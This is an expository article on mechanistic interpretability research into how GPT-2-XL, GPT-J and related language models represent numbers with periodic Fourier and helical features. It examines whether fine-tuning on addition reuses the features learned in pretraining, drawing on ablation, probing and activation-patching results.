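# Do Language Models Fine-Tuned on Arithmetic Reuse the Fourier and Helical Number Features Learned in Pretraining?

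## Number tokens, periodic features and the number helix

Language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text, and many of them can also add, although nobody programmed them to. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of neural networks, have repeatedly found that the vector representing a whole number inside such a model contains periodic components, which return to the same value every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, and a component that grows with the number. The periodic components form during pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, before the model gets any dedicated training in arithmetic. It is less clear what happens to them when the model is then trained further on arithmetic.

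### From text to scores

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. A number token is a whole number that has its own entry in that vocabulary. In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters, every whole number from 0 to 520 is one token, so 108 enters the model as a single item rather than as three digits. Some numbers above 520 have no token of their own. GPT-J has single tokens for 0 to 361. Llama 3 has them for 0 to 999 and splits longer numbers into chunks of up to three digits, while Gemma 2 uses a separate token for each digit.

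A token is only an entry in a list, so the model has to learn in training that 108 is next to 107 and ends in the same digit as 98. The first place it can store this information is the embedding, the learned vector that represents a token when it enters the model.

From there the vector passes through the layers. The usual way to describe the passage comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At each token position runs a vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it:

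hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ + MLPₗ

Here hₗ is the residual stream after layer l. Attnₗ is the output of the attention layer, which can bring information about 15 and 93 from earlier positions in the text to the position where the answer has to appear. MLPₗ is the output of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Each layer only adds to the stream, although an addition can cancel what was there before. A circuit is the set of components that carries out a given task, together with the connections between them.

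After the last layer, an output matrix turns the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. For a sum whose answer is a single token, the relevant logits are those of the number tokens, of which GPT-2-XL has 521. Because the residual stream is a running sum, a researcher can also apply the output matrix to one layer's output and see which numbers get the highest scores from that layer.

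Some models have tied embeddings, meaning they use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores. In such a model, training that adjusts the output scores also directly changes the input vectors, which will matter for explaining where the periodic features come from.

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a narrower task, such as addition. Training from scratch uses the same architecture and task but starts from random weights. Comparing the two is the natural way to see what pretraining contributes.

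### Residues and waves

The residue of n modulo T, written n mod T, is the remainder after dividing n by T. The residue mod 2 gives a number's parity, and the residue mod 10 is its last digit. Residues are useful for addition because the residue of a sum depends only on the residues of its terms. For example, the last digit of 15 + 93 depends only on the 5 and the 3. The residues mod 2 and mod 5 together determine the residue mod 10, because 2 and 5 share no factor greater than 1, so an even number that leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 5 must end in 8.

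A wave with period T takes the same value for all numbers with the same residue mod T, which links residues to Fourier analysis. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) looks for such waves in the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 520, arranged in order. Each coordinate of the embedding gives a list of 521 values. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites this list as a constant plus a sum of sine and cosine waves, and the size of each wave shows how much of the list's variation has that period. Combining the sizes over all coordinates gives a single magnitude for each wave.

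The longest wave in their set has period 520 and completes one cycle over the whole range. Component k completes k cycles, so its period is 520/k and its frequency is k/520. Components 52, 104, 208 and 260 therefore have periods 10, 5, 2.5 and 2, and 2 is the shortest period that whole numbers can show. In GPT-2-XL's number embeddings, these four components have larger magnitudes than their neighbours, and such peaks are called Fourier spikes. Zhou and colleagues found similar patterns in other pretrained models. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained system they examined, including older word embeddings.

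No two whole numbers are 2.5 apart, but a wave of period 2.5 still repeats every five whole numbers because it is a harmonic of the wave of period 5. Its frequency is 1/2.5 = 2/5, so it completes two cycles as n advances by 5. At n = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 the cosine wave takes the values 1, −0.81, 0.31, 0.31 and −0.81, and at n = 5 it returns to 1. The cosine wave of period 5 takes the values 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Both periods encode only n mod 5, but they arrange the five residues in a different order around the circle. Fu and colleagues therefore measure the total power of a period T by adding the power at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T and so on up to (T−1)/T. By this measure, all four GPT-2-XL spikes belong to period 10.

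The transform also works on logits. For a given sum, the scores of the numbers from 0 to 520 form a list of 521 values, and a layer that favours all even numbers produces a spike at period 2. Zhou and colleagues count components from k = 50 upwards (periods of 10.4 or less) as high-frequency and the rest as low-frequency. Component 52, which has a period of about 10, is just above this threshold, so all the components related to the last digit count as high-frequency.

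### A worked sum: 15 + 93

Zhou and colleagues' running example, the prompt "Put together 15 and 93", shows how residues and approximate size can combine into an exact answer. Both numbers are odd, so the sum is 0 mod 2. Their residues mod 5 are 0 and 3, so the sum is 3 mod 5. Their last digits are 5 and 3, so the sum ends in 8.

Those residues leave 52 candidates between 0 and 520: 8, 18, 28 and so on up to 518. More information about parity or last digits cannot narrow these down, but a rough estimate of the size can. Any estimate between 103 and 113 is closer to 108 than to any other candidate, so combining it with the residues gives exactly 108.

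In a network, the selection is softer because layers add waves to the logits, and the number with the highest total is selected. Suppose three cosine waves of equal strength, with periods 2, 5 and 10, all peak at 108. Their contributions are as follows:

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 103 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 106 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
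| 107 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| 108 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 109 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| 118 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The close neighbours 107 and 109 score far lower than the right answer, 108, but 98 and 118 tie with it. A slow wave has to break the tie. If that wave has period 520 and the same strength as the others, its value at 98 is only 0.007 lower than at 108, so the slow components have to be strong, or there have to be several of them. In GPT-2-XL fine-tuned on addition, Zhou and colleagues found that the five largest components of the final logits, slow and fast together, were enough to put the peak for this sum at 108, even though the slow ones did not peak exactly there.

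### The helix

Waves alone leave out the part of the representation that grows with the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a formula that holds both. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three pretrained models without any fine-tuning on arithmetic, on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. Their claim is that the residual stream at the token of a number a has approximately the form

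h(a) = C B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

B(a) is a list of nine values that depend only on the number a. C is a matrix with nine columns, each a direction in the residual stream, and it has to be fitted to the model at each layer. With a single period, the formula would describe an ordinary helix, with the point going round a circle while moving along a straight line as a grows. With four periods, there are four circles that share one line, which Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalized helix.

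The linear entry a encodes size. The T = 2 circle encodes parity and reduces to the two points 1 and −1, since sin(πa) is zero for every whole number. The T = 5 circle encodes the residue mod 5, and the T = 10 circle encodes the last digit. The numbers from 0 to 99 go around the T = 100 circle once, so it encodes the last two digits and, within that range, approximate size. This overlap with the linear entry shows up in the GPT-J fit, where the direction of the T = 100 sine is close to that of the linear part. The other directions are mostly at right angles to one another.

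A number's place on each circle is an angle, 360° times a/T with the full turns taken off.

| Number | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 54° |
| 93 | 180° | 216° | 108° | 334.8° |
| 108 | 0° | 216° | 288° | 28.8° |

In each column, the first two angles add up to the third, ignoring full turns. A procedure that adds numbers by combining such angles is called the Clock algorithm.

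Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the periods 2, 5 and 10 from spikes in the Fourier spectrum of GPT-J's residual stream after its first layer. They were more cautious about low-frequency components, and chose a period of 100 partly because its component had a large magnitude and partly because people write numbers in base 10. The spike at period 2 appeared when they analysed 360 numbers but vanished with 361. One likely reason is that 361 is odd, so no component of the transform has a period of exactly 2. They kept this period because later tests showed that it mattered for the model's answers. The linear part of the formula is also limited, because along the main direction of variation, GPT-J's number vectors change almost linearly up to 99 and then jump at 100. This suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. The formula therefore describes numbers below 100 well in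 these models, but the evidence doesn't establish that a single helix runs from 0 to 520.

### How to test for a feature

A Fourier spectrum shows how vectors vary, but not whether a simple readout could recover a residue from them or whether the model uses that residue. Researchers test both with separate tools.

The first of the two calls for a linear probe, a simple classifier that someone trains on a model's vectors to predict a property such as n mod 10. Fu and colleagues tested theirs on numbers that they had held out from the probe's training. Raw accuracy is hard to compare across periods, because guessing is right half the time for mod 2 and a tenth of the time for mod 10. They therefore report Cohen's kappa, which for residue classes of equal size is

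κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

Kappa rescales a probe's accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 100%, with negative values for probes that do worse than guessing. A probe for the last digit that is right 55% of the time has a kappa of 50%. On the number embeddings of pretrained GPT-2-XL, Fu and colleagues obtained kappas of 99.8% for mod 2, 98.4% for mod 5 and 99.4% for mod 10, but −12.8% for mod 7. A successful probe shows that the vectors have separable residue classes, which a spike at period T does not guarantee.

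A successful probe shows that a model contains information, but the model may never use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, highlights this as a point on which interpretability research still has to be careful about its conclusions. To show that a model uses the information, one has to intervene on the model and check whether its answers change.

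Zhou and colleagues intervene on the model by removing chosen frequencies. They replace the output of an attention or MLP layer with the closest vector whose effect on the number logits contains none of those frequencies, which is a projection. A low-pass filter removes high frequencies and keeps low ones, and a high-pass filter does the reverse. If the model needs high frequencies to compute the last digit, a low-pass filter should produce answers of about the right size with wrong last digits. The pattern of errors matters more than the drop in accuracy, because almost any damage to a network can lower accuracy, and later layers may work poorly on vectors unlike those in training.

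For activation patching, Kantamneni and Tegmark run a model on a sum a + b and store the residual stream at the token of a. They then run it on a different sum, a′ + b, and replace the vector at a′ with the stored one. If the logit of the answer to a + b rises, the stored vector carries information that the answer depends on. They average the rise over 100 pairs of prompts.

The method can also test the helix itself by transplanting the vector that the formula predicts in place of the real one. At the best layer of GPT-J, the real vector raised the logit of the right answer by 8.34 on average, and the helix raised it by 7.21. The nine directions of greatest variation in the data, a general-purpose summary of the same size, raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial in a by only 3.09. When Kantamneni and Tegmark shuffled the numbers before fitting the helix, it had no such effect, so the original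 result was not just due to a formula flexible enough to fit anything. On some other tasks, including integer division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than the general-purpose summary. GPT-J's number vectors evidently contain more than the formula captures, though it captures most of what matters for addition.

### What fine-tuning inherits

The features described above exist before any training on arithmetic. GPT-2-XL uses such features to calculate after it is fine-tuned on addition, but the same architecture shows none of them when it learns the same sums from scratch. This contrast establishes that pretraining matters, but not which parts of the fine-tuned model's method come from pretraining and which develop during fine-tuning.

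The fine-tuned model may inherit a whole calculation that the pretrained model already carries out with some errors, and only make it more accurate. It may instead inherit only the number features and use them to learn a way of adding that the pretrained model did not have. Or the contrast with a model trained from scratch may depend on tokenization. Training on addition may not push such a model to form periodic features when every number is a single token, but the model might well form them if the same exercises split numbers into several tokens.

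## The central experiment: GPT-2-XL fine-tuned on addition and trained from scratch

Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition twice, once from its pretrained weights and once from random weights, and then examined the inside of both networks. All three explanations of the contrast start from their findings. They described the experiment first in a June 2024 preprint and then in a version published at NeurIPS later that year. They reported the same accuracies in both, but in the conference version they corrected one sentence, qualified one claim and added a statement of limitations.

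### The task and the training

The task is to add two whole numbers between 0 and 260. No sum exceeds 520, and GPT-2-XL has a single token for every whole number up to 520. The model can therefore answer in one step by choosing among 521 number tokens, without writing the answer digit by digit or carrying from one token to the next.

Each pair of numbers is phrased in one of five ways, such as "Calculate 15 + 93", "What is the sum of 15 and 93?" or "Put together 15 and 93". Zhou and colleagues shuffled the questions and split them into 27,400 for training, 3,420 for validation and 3,420 for testing. The total of 34,240 is close to 34,191, the number of unordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 260, including pairs of a number with itself. The data therefore probably contain each pair only once, in one order, so a model could not learn the answer to 15 + 93 from 93 + 15.

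In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues wrote that they generated various phrasings for each pair of numbers, so the same sum could have appeared in the training set in one wording and in the test set in another. In the conference version, they state that each pair has a single phrasing, and the size of the dataset is consistent with that.

The test sums are new to the model but similar to sums it was trained on. Four fifths of all pairs are in the training set, so a test sum such as 15 + 93 nearly always has neighbours there, such as 15 + 92 or 16 + 93. A high test score shows that the model does more than recall pairs it has seen, but not that it could add numbers outside the range or numbers that never occurred in its training sums.

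Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained model for 50 epochs (passes through the training set) in batches of 16 questions, for a total of about 86,000 weight updates. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, fell steadily from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to zero. The fine-tuned model answered 99.74% of the test sums correctly, missing about 9 of 3,420.

### From a rough answer to an exact one

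Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to test whether the fine-tuned model calculates these answers or retrieves them. This method applies the output matrix to the residual stream after every layer, as though that layer were the last, and records which number scores highest. They reasoned that if the model retrieved stored answers, certain layers should map the question straight to its answer, as an MLP layer can map a country to its capital.

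The model approaches the answer gradually. Between layers 20 and 30, the highest-scoring number is seldom the exact answer but is often within 10 of it, and later layers correct it. The share of predictions within 10 of the answer and the share within 2 both rise in earlier layers than the share of exact answers.

The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to intermediate layers, although that matrix was trained to work on the final layer. Low accuracy at layer 25 therefore means that the exact answer is not yet in a form the matrix can decode. The model might already represent the last digit in another form at that layer, which this method would miss. The result does show that the approximate size of the answer becomes decodable before the exact number.

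### Waves in what the layers add

Zhou and colleagues also applied the output matrix to each layer's own contribution. For 15 + 93 = 108, the MLP in layer 33 raises the scores of all even numbers. The attention output of layer 40 gives higher scores to numbers congruent to 108 mod 5 and mod 10, and the MLP in layer 45 gives higher scores to numbers ending in 8. Most MLP layers also score numbers close to 108 above numbers far from it, whereas nearly all attention layers show the repeating patterns.

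Zhou and colleagues concluded that the layers perform what they call approximation, giving high scores to the numbers near the correct answer, and classification, giving high scores to every number with the correct residue for some modulus. A single layer can do some of each.

To check that the patterns were not peculiar to one sum, Zhou and colleagues computed the Fourier spectrum of the logits from each attention and MLP layer over the last 15 layers, for every test question, and averaged the results. Both kinds of layer have spikes at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, with little power at the other high frequencies. The MLP layers also have strong low-frequency components, which the attention layers lack. The same four spikes appeared when they wrote the sums in another format, "15,93+", so the spikes do not depend on English phrasing. They also reported spikes after fine-tuning the model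 on multiplication.

In the worked sum, five waves were enough to pick out 108 even though the slow ones peaked elsewhere. A wave of period 520 advances by only 0.7° from one whole number to the next, so its phase has to be right to within about a third of a degree for the peak to fall on 108 rather than 107 or 109, whereas a wave of period 2 has only two possible positions. The slow waves can be inexact because the fast waves distinguish between the numbers near their peaks.

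Zhou and colleagues tested this account by keeping only one wave in the output of every attention and MLP layer. When they kept only the period-2 wave, 99.59% of the model's predictions had the correct parity. When they kept only the period-520 wave, about 96.5% of the predictions were wrong, but they were spread around the correct answer in roughly a bell curve, which suggests that this slowest wave provides little more than the answer's approximate size.

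### The frequency filter as a projection

To find out whether the model needs these waves, Zhou and colleagues applied the low-pass and high-pass filters introduced in the previous section.

Let x be the vector that a layer is about to add to the residual stream. Multiplying it by the output matrix W gives the 521 number logits, and multiplying those by the Fourier matrix F gives the strengths of the waves in them, with one coefficient for the sine and one for the cosine of each period. A third matrix, B, has a 1 on its diagonal for every coefficient to remove and zeros everywhere else. The filter replaces x with the vector y that solves

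minimise ‖x − y‖² subject to B F W y = 0

The constraint requires every unwanted coefficient to be zero. The vectors that meet it form a subspace, and y is the point in that subspace nearest to x, which is the orthogonal projection of x. If the columns of a matrix N are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, then y = N Nᵀx.

The simplest case is the removal of period 2, which has a single coefficient because its sine is zero at every whole number. That coefficient equals c·x for some fixed vector c, and the filtered vector is

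y = x − (c·x / c·c) c

Taking the dot product of both sides with c gives c·y = 0, so this layer's logits no longer contain the parity wave. The change to x is no larger than this removal requires.

The filter finds the nearest vector in the residual stream, not the nearest list of logits, so it can also change the frequencies it is meant to keep. If d·x is the coefficient of another wave, filtering changes it by −(c·x / c·c)(c·d), which is zero for every x only when c and d are at right angles. The filter also changes only the part of the residual stream that directly affects the number logits. GPT-2-XL's residual stream has 1,600 dimensions and there are only 521 number logits, so a layer can still pass information to later layers in directions the filter leaves unchanged. The ablations therefore test whether the model needs certain waves in the layers' direct contributions to the answer,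 but they do not remove all periodic information from the network.

The boundary between low and high frequencies is again component 50, which has a period of 10.4. The filter always keeps the constant component, since adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change any prediction. Removing the low frequencies sets 98 coefficients to zero, while removing the high frequencies sets 421 to zero and so constrains the layer's output much more.

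The filter formula in their appendix is not quite consistent with this boundary. It counts rows of the Fourier matrix, which has two rows for each period, so a threshold of 50 rows would put the cutoff at component 25, or a period of about 21. The two readings differ only for periods between about 10 and 21, and periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 are on the high-frequency side under both. Zhou and colleagues did not release the code that would show which cutoff they used.

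### Which layers need which frequencies

They filtered the attention outputs, the MLP outputs or both, and ran the fine-tuned model on the test set each time.

| Layers filtered | Frequencies removed | Accuracy | Validation loss | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 99.74% | 0.0073 | |
| MLP | Low | 35.89% | 2.1399 | Multiples of 10 |
| Attention | Low | 99.12% | 0.0352 | |
| Attention and MLP | Low | 5.94% | 4.0842 | |
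| Attention | High | 78.36% | 0.5943 | Less than 6 |
| MLP | High | 98.10% | 0.1213 | |
| Attention and MLP | High | 27.08% | 1.8598 | |

Removing the low frequencies from the MLP layers makes almost two thirds of the answers wrong. Every wrong answer differs from the correct one by a multiple of 10, such as 10, 50 or 100, so its last digit is still correct.

Removing the high frequencies from the attention layers makes about a fifth of the answers wrong, but none is off by 6 or more. In these errors, the model gets the approximate size right and the last digit wrong. Each of these filters therefore disrupts one part of the calculation and leaves the other intact. The error patterns also suggest that the filter had only small side effects on the frequencies it kept, at least in these two cases.

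The remaining single filters have little effect. Zhou and colleagues write that removing low frequencies from attention, or high frequencies from the MLPs, does not affect performance. That is slightly too strong, since test errors rise from about 9 to about 30 with the attention filter and about 65 with the MLP filter. Still, the model answers 98.10% of the test sums correctly after the MLP layers lose 421 coefficients, so it is hard to argue that their high-frequency output is indispensable.

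The high-frequency part of the MLP output is still useful, however, as the combined filters show. Removing high frequencies from attention lowers accuracy by 21.4 percentage points and removing them from the MLPs lowers it by 1.6, but removing them from both lowers it by 72.7, about three times the sum of the separate losses. This is probably because the MLP layers can often supply the last digit when attention no longer does, so accuracy falls sharply only when neither can. The MLP in layer 33, which favors even numbers, is an example of an MLP layer that classifies.

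The low frequencies show a weaker version of the same effect. Removing them from the attention modules barely reduces accuracy if the MLPs keep theirs, but lowers it from 35.89% to 5.94% if they have also been removed from the MLPs. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues credited approximation primarily to "the MLP modules alone". In the conference version, they add that the attention modules contribute too, which fits the table better. MLP layers therefore mainly approximate and attention layers mainly classify, but the division is not strict.

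Zhou and colleagues wrote at the start of section 3.3 of the preprint that high frequencies approximate the size of the answer and low frequencies perform the modular part. This reverses what they say elsewhere in the preprint and contradicts both the table and the errors. They corrected it in the conference version, where low frequencies approximate the size and high frequencies compute the residues.

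With high frequencies removed from all layers, the model still gets 27.08% of answers exactly right, compared with about 3.5% when only the wave of period 520 remains. The low-frequency components together therefore locate the answer much more precisely than the slowest one alone. This model needs both low and high frequencies to reach near-perfect accuracy.

### The same network from random weights

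For comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL from random weights on the same data, this time for 500 epochs with an initial learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴. After training converged, the model answered 94.44% of the test sums correctly. It made about 190 errors, compared with about 9 for the fine-tuned model. Every answer was within 2 of the correct one, and many of the wrong answers were off by one.

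In the model trained from scratch, the spectrum of the number embeddings has no high-frequency peaks, and neither do the spectra of the attention and MLP logits over the last 15 layers. A plot of what each of those layers adds also lacks the repeating patterns seen in the fine-tuned model. According to Zhou and colleagues, the MLP in layer 40 determines the prediction by itself. In the fine-tuned model, many layers contribute to the answer.

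Zhou and colleagues expected a model that retrieves stored answers to have layers that produce them directly. The network trained from scratch fits that description better than the fine-tuned one, because its answer appears at a single layer. But it also answers most unseen sums correctly, so it can't be working from a list of memorised pairs. An answer that appears at one layer is therefore consistent with calculation as well as recall.

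How the network trained from scratch arrives at its answers is less clear. Zhou and colleagues say it only approximates, without any modular addition, and its small errors are consistent with that. Interpolating between neighbouring sums in the training set would also produce errors of 1 or 2, but they did not test this possibility. The network finds the exact answer most of the time, whereas the fine-tuned model gets only 27.08% of the sums right without its high frequencies. So the network trained from scratch must have learned something other than the fine-tuned model's method with the modular addition removed.

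Zhou and colleagues describe this network in two ways that seem to contradict each other. In the abstract, they write that models trained from scratch "only exploit low-frequency features", but in the body they write that the model has no Fourier features at all. The two statements can be reconciled if "Fourier features" in the body means spikes at high frequencies. Any list of logits has a Fourier transform, and if the logits form a smooth hump around the correct answer, that transform consists mostly of low-frequency components and has no spikes.

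The wording in the body of the paper is closer to the measurements. Zhou and colleagues found no spikes in the spectrum of the model trained from scratch. They report filter ablations only for the fine-tuned model, so this experiment doesn't show which frequencies the model trained from scratch depends on. Its spectrum and small errors make it plausible that it exploits low frequencies, but this is an inference that no reported intervention supports.

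### Limits of the design

The comparison is meant to isolate the effect of pretraining, but the two runs also differ in their training schedules. The network that started from random weights trained for ten times as many epochs, with an initial learning rate ten times as high. Too little training is therefore unlikely to explain its lower accuracy. The difference in learning rates is also reasonable, because random weights have much further to move.

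The schedules may still affect which features each network ends up with. Small updates tend to keep a pretrained model close to where it began, so features from pretraining can survive fine-tuning even if they are not the best ones for the task. The model trained from scratch might have reached a different solution with different settings, but Zhou and colleagues do not report trying other learning rates or optimizers for it. Their result therefore covers only one training recipe and does not establish what the GPT-2-XL architecture can learn from these sums.

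The gap between 9 errors and 190 is far too large to come from the choice of test questions, but it comes from only two trained networks. Another random starting point might have produced a better or worse network, or one with periodic features. Zhou and colleagues state in the checklist accompanying the conference version that they used five random seeds, but the error bars they refer to are for GPT-2-small, a model with 124 million parameters. They report no repeated runs for GPT-2-XL, either fine-tuned or trained from scratch.

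Fu and colleagues later trained smaller networks from scratch on sums in which every number was one token, and the representations varied with the optimizer and the random seed. Because results can vary this way, a single network without spikes is good evidence that training on addition does not always produce them, but it would take repeated runs to show that it never does in GPT-2-XL.

The choice of numbers also limits the result. Because each operand and each sum is a single token, a network with random weights cannot read the digits from the input, and it never has to produce the last digit separately. Pretraining has already exposed GPT-2-XL to these tokens in ordinary text. With only one tokenizer, the experiment does not show whether pretraining is needed in general or only when the sums fit into single tokens. Results from training from scratch on longer numbers are relevant to this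 question. In the limitations section of the conference version, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment is restricted to operands up to 260. They expect other models to use Fourier features as well, "possibly with a more complicated strategy".

Fu and colleagues say that a Fourier spectrum alone is not reliable evidence that a model has learned modular structure, and they cite the work of Zhou and colleagues as one example. This objection applies to conclusions drawn from the embeddings' spectra. It has less force against the account of the fine-tuned model's layers, because the filters there changed the answers as expected if the account is right.

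Even for those layers, the evidence covers only the later part of the calculation. Zhou and colleagues analysed how each layer's output at the answer position affects the scores of possible sums. They showed that attention in layer 40 favours numbers ending in 8, as the correct sum, 108, does. They did not trace how the network gets from the residues of 15 and 93 to the residue of their sum. A Clock algorithm would produce this preference for numbers ending in 8, but a learned table of digit pairs might too.

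The fine-tuned model starts with number embeddings that contain periodic features, but it also starts with 48 layers of pretrained attention and MLP weights, so we cannot tell from the main comparison which of these matters. Zhou and colleagues tested the embeddings separately in GPT-2-small by giving a randomly initialised network only the pretrained embeddings, but they did not report the same test for GPT-2-XL.

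The most important missing measurements are the logit lens, the spectra of the layers' outputs and the filter ablations for GPT-2-XL just before fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues did publish the spectrum of the model's number embeddings at that stage, and it already has the spikes, but they did not report the other three. It is therefore unclear whether attention in layer 40 already favoured the correct last digit or learned to do so during the 50 epochs of fine-tuning.

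## The view that fine-tuning sharpens a calculation already present

On this view, a pretrained model already adds with periodic features, though not very accurately, and fine-tuning makes the same calculation more accurate. If attention in layer 40 of GPT-2-XL already favoured the correct last digit before fine-tuning, the 50 epochs of training on sums added little that was new. The best evidence comes from larger pretrained models that can add without any fine-tuning on arithmetic and whose inner workings resemble those of the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL.

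The main studies of these models show that pretraining can produce a calculation of this kind. They did not involve fine-tuning, so the claim that fine-tuning keeps and improves that calculation is an inference.

### Addition by rotation

The calculation in question is the Clock algorithm, which adds two numbers by adding their angles on a circle. A network with periodic features holds the cosine and sine of each angle, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle, and adding the coordinates of two points does not give the point at the combined angle. That point comes from two identities, in which a and b are angles:

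cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

Take 27 + 46 on the circle of period 10, where each whole number is 36° further round than the last. Without full turns, 27 is at 252° and 46 is at 216°. The cosines are −0.309 and −0.809, and the sines are −0.951 and −0.588. The identities give

cosine of the sum: (−0.309)(−0.809) − (−0.951)(−0.588) = 0.250 − 0.559 = −0.309

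sine of the sum: (−0.951)(−0.809) + (−0.309)(−0.588) = 0.769 + 0.182 = 0.951

These are the coordinates of the point at 108°, three steps of 36° from zero, so the sum ends in 3. The two angles add up to 468°, and subtracting a full turn of 360° leaves 108°, just as subtracting ten from 7 + 6 = 13 leaves 3.

The network still has to turn this point into scores for the possible answers. It can give each candidate c the score cos(108° − 36° × c), which is 1 for 73, 0.81 for 72 and 74, and −1 for 68 and 78. The candidates 63 and 83 also score 1, so they tie with 73, as happened with the candidates for 15 + 93.

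Scoring a candidate answer is easier than computing products such as cos a cos b. The score is the cosine of a difference, cos(x − y) = cos x cos y + sin x sin y. When y is the angle of a fixed candidate, cos y and sin y are constants that can sit in the output matrix, so the score is a weighted sum of cos x and sin x. In cos a cos b, both factors change with the question. A weighted sum of the inputs cannot multiply them, so the network has to use the nonlinear parts of its attention or MLP layers.

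Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) described the algorithm in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* and called it Fourier multiplication. They trained a one-layer transformer, much smaller than GPT-2-XL, to add numbers modulo 113. The network started from random weights and learned to use five frequencies, with periods between about 2.2 and 8.1. Because 113 is prime, the wave for each frequency peaks only at the correct answer. Adding the five waves widens the gap between that answer and the runner-up.

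Nanda and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the network's predictions much worse, while keeping only the components the algorithm uses at those frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, and accuracy did not change.

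A circle fits addition modulo 113 exactly because the sums wrap around. Ordinary sums do not wrap around, so the small network's result makes the Clock a plausible method for language models but does not show that they use it.

### How GPT-J adds

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the Clock in three pretrained models, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. All three models were less accurate on larger numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark gave no solved examples, but they added text to each prompt because a bare "a+b=" gave much worse results. They told GPT-J and Pythia to output only a number, and introduced each sum to Llama as a correct addition problem.

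To fit the helix to a model, they first used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce the residual stream at the operand's token to 100 dimensions. They then used linear regression to find the matrix that best maps a number's nine helix values to that reduced vector. In the patching test on GPT-J, the fitted helix had 86% of the full vector's effect, compared with 73% for the top nine PCA directions. The circles without the linear component had 82%, so the periodic part accounts for most of the helix's effect.

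When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched in its predictions for the other 20%, it still beat the PCA baseline. Deleting the helix directions from the residual stream damaged GPT-J's addition about as much as deleting the whole vector. A model without any arithmetic fine-tuning therefore represents its operands in the form that the Clock requires, and depends on that form when it adds.

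A further calculation suggests why the circles are useful for addition. The numbers from 0 to 99 lie very nearly on a straight line in GPT-J (R² = 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit). When Kantamneni and Tegmark tried adding by position along this line, they got fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 right, while GPT-J gets more than 80% right. Even small deviations from the line are enough to turn 73 into 72 or 74, and the fast circles separate those neighbours.

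The model must produce the answer at the last token of the prompt, where the residual stream fits the same formula with a + b in place of a. At some layers, this nine-value fit restored the right answer better than 27 principal directions did. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix for the sum in all three models and took it as compelling evidence for the Clock. It is weaker evidence than the operand helix, since a model could compute the sum by another method and still write the result in this form. The intermediate steps therefore matter, and Kantamneni and Tegmark traced them in GPT-J, whose MLPs are the simplest of the three for this kind of analysis.

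They measured each component's total effect on the answer by patching its output. They then patched only the direct path from the component to the logits, to measure how much of that effect bypasses later layers. A component with a large total effect and a small direct one influences the answer mainly through later layers.

Attention heads are the parallel units that make up an attention layer, and GPT-J has 448 of them, 16 in each of its 28 layers. Twenty heads account for about 84% of the heads' combined effect. Eleven of these 20, including nine in layers 9–14, attend to the tokens of a and b and move the operand helices to the last token.

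MLPs 14–18 then build the helix of a + b. Their outputs fit this helix better with each layer, and they affect the answer mostly through later layers. MLPs 19–27 read the helix and write to the logits, with help from five heads that pass it on directly. The remaining four heads, in layers 15–18, carry both the operands and the sum and may help build the sum's helix. Not every MLP in these ranges matters, and 11 MLPs provide 95% of the combined effect of all 28.

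The same division appears in single neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark selected 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, and found that GPT-J could still complete 80% of the test prompts with all the others fixed at their average values. The inputs to the selected neurons rise and fall with a, b and a + b, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted each input with a formula made of linear terms and cosines with those four periods. Replacing the real inputs with the formulas preserved roughly 75% of the model's performance. The formulas depend mostly on a and b in MLPs 14–18, and mostly on a + b in MLPs 19–27.

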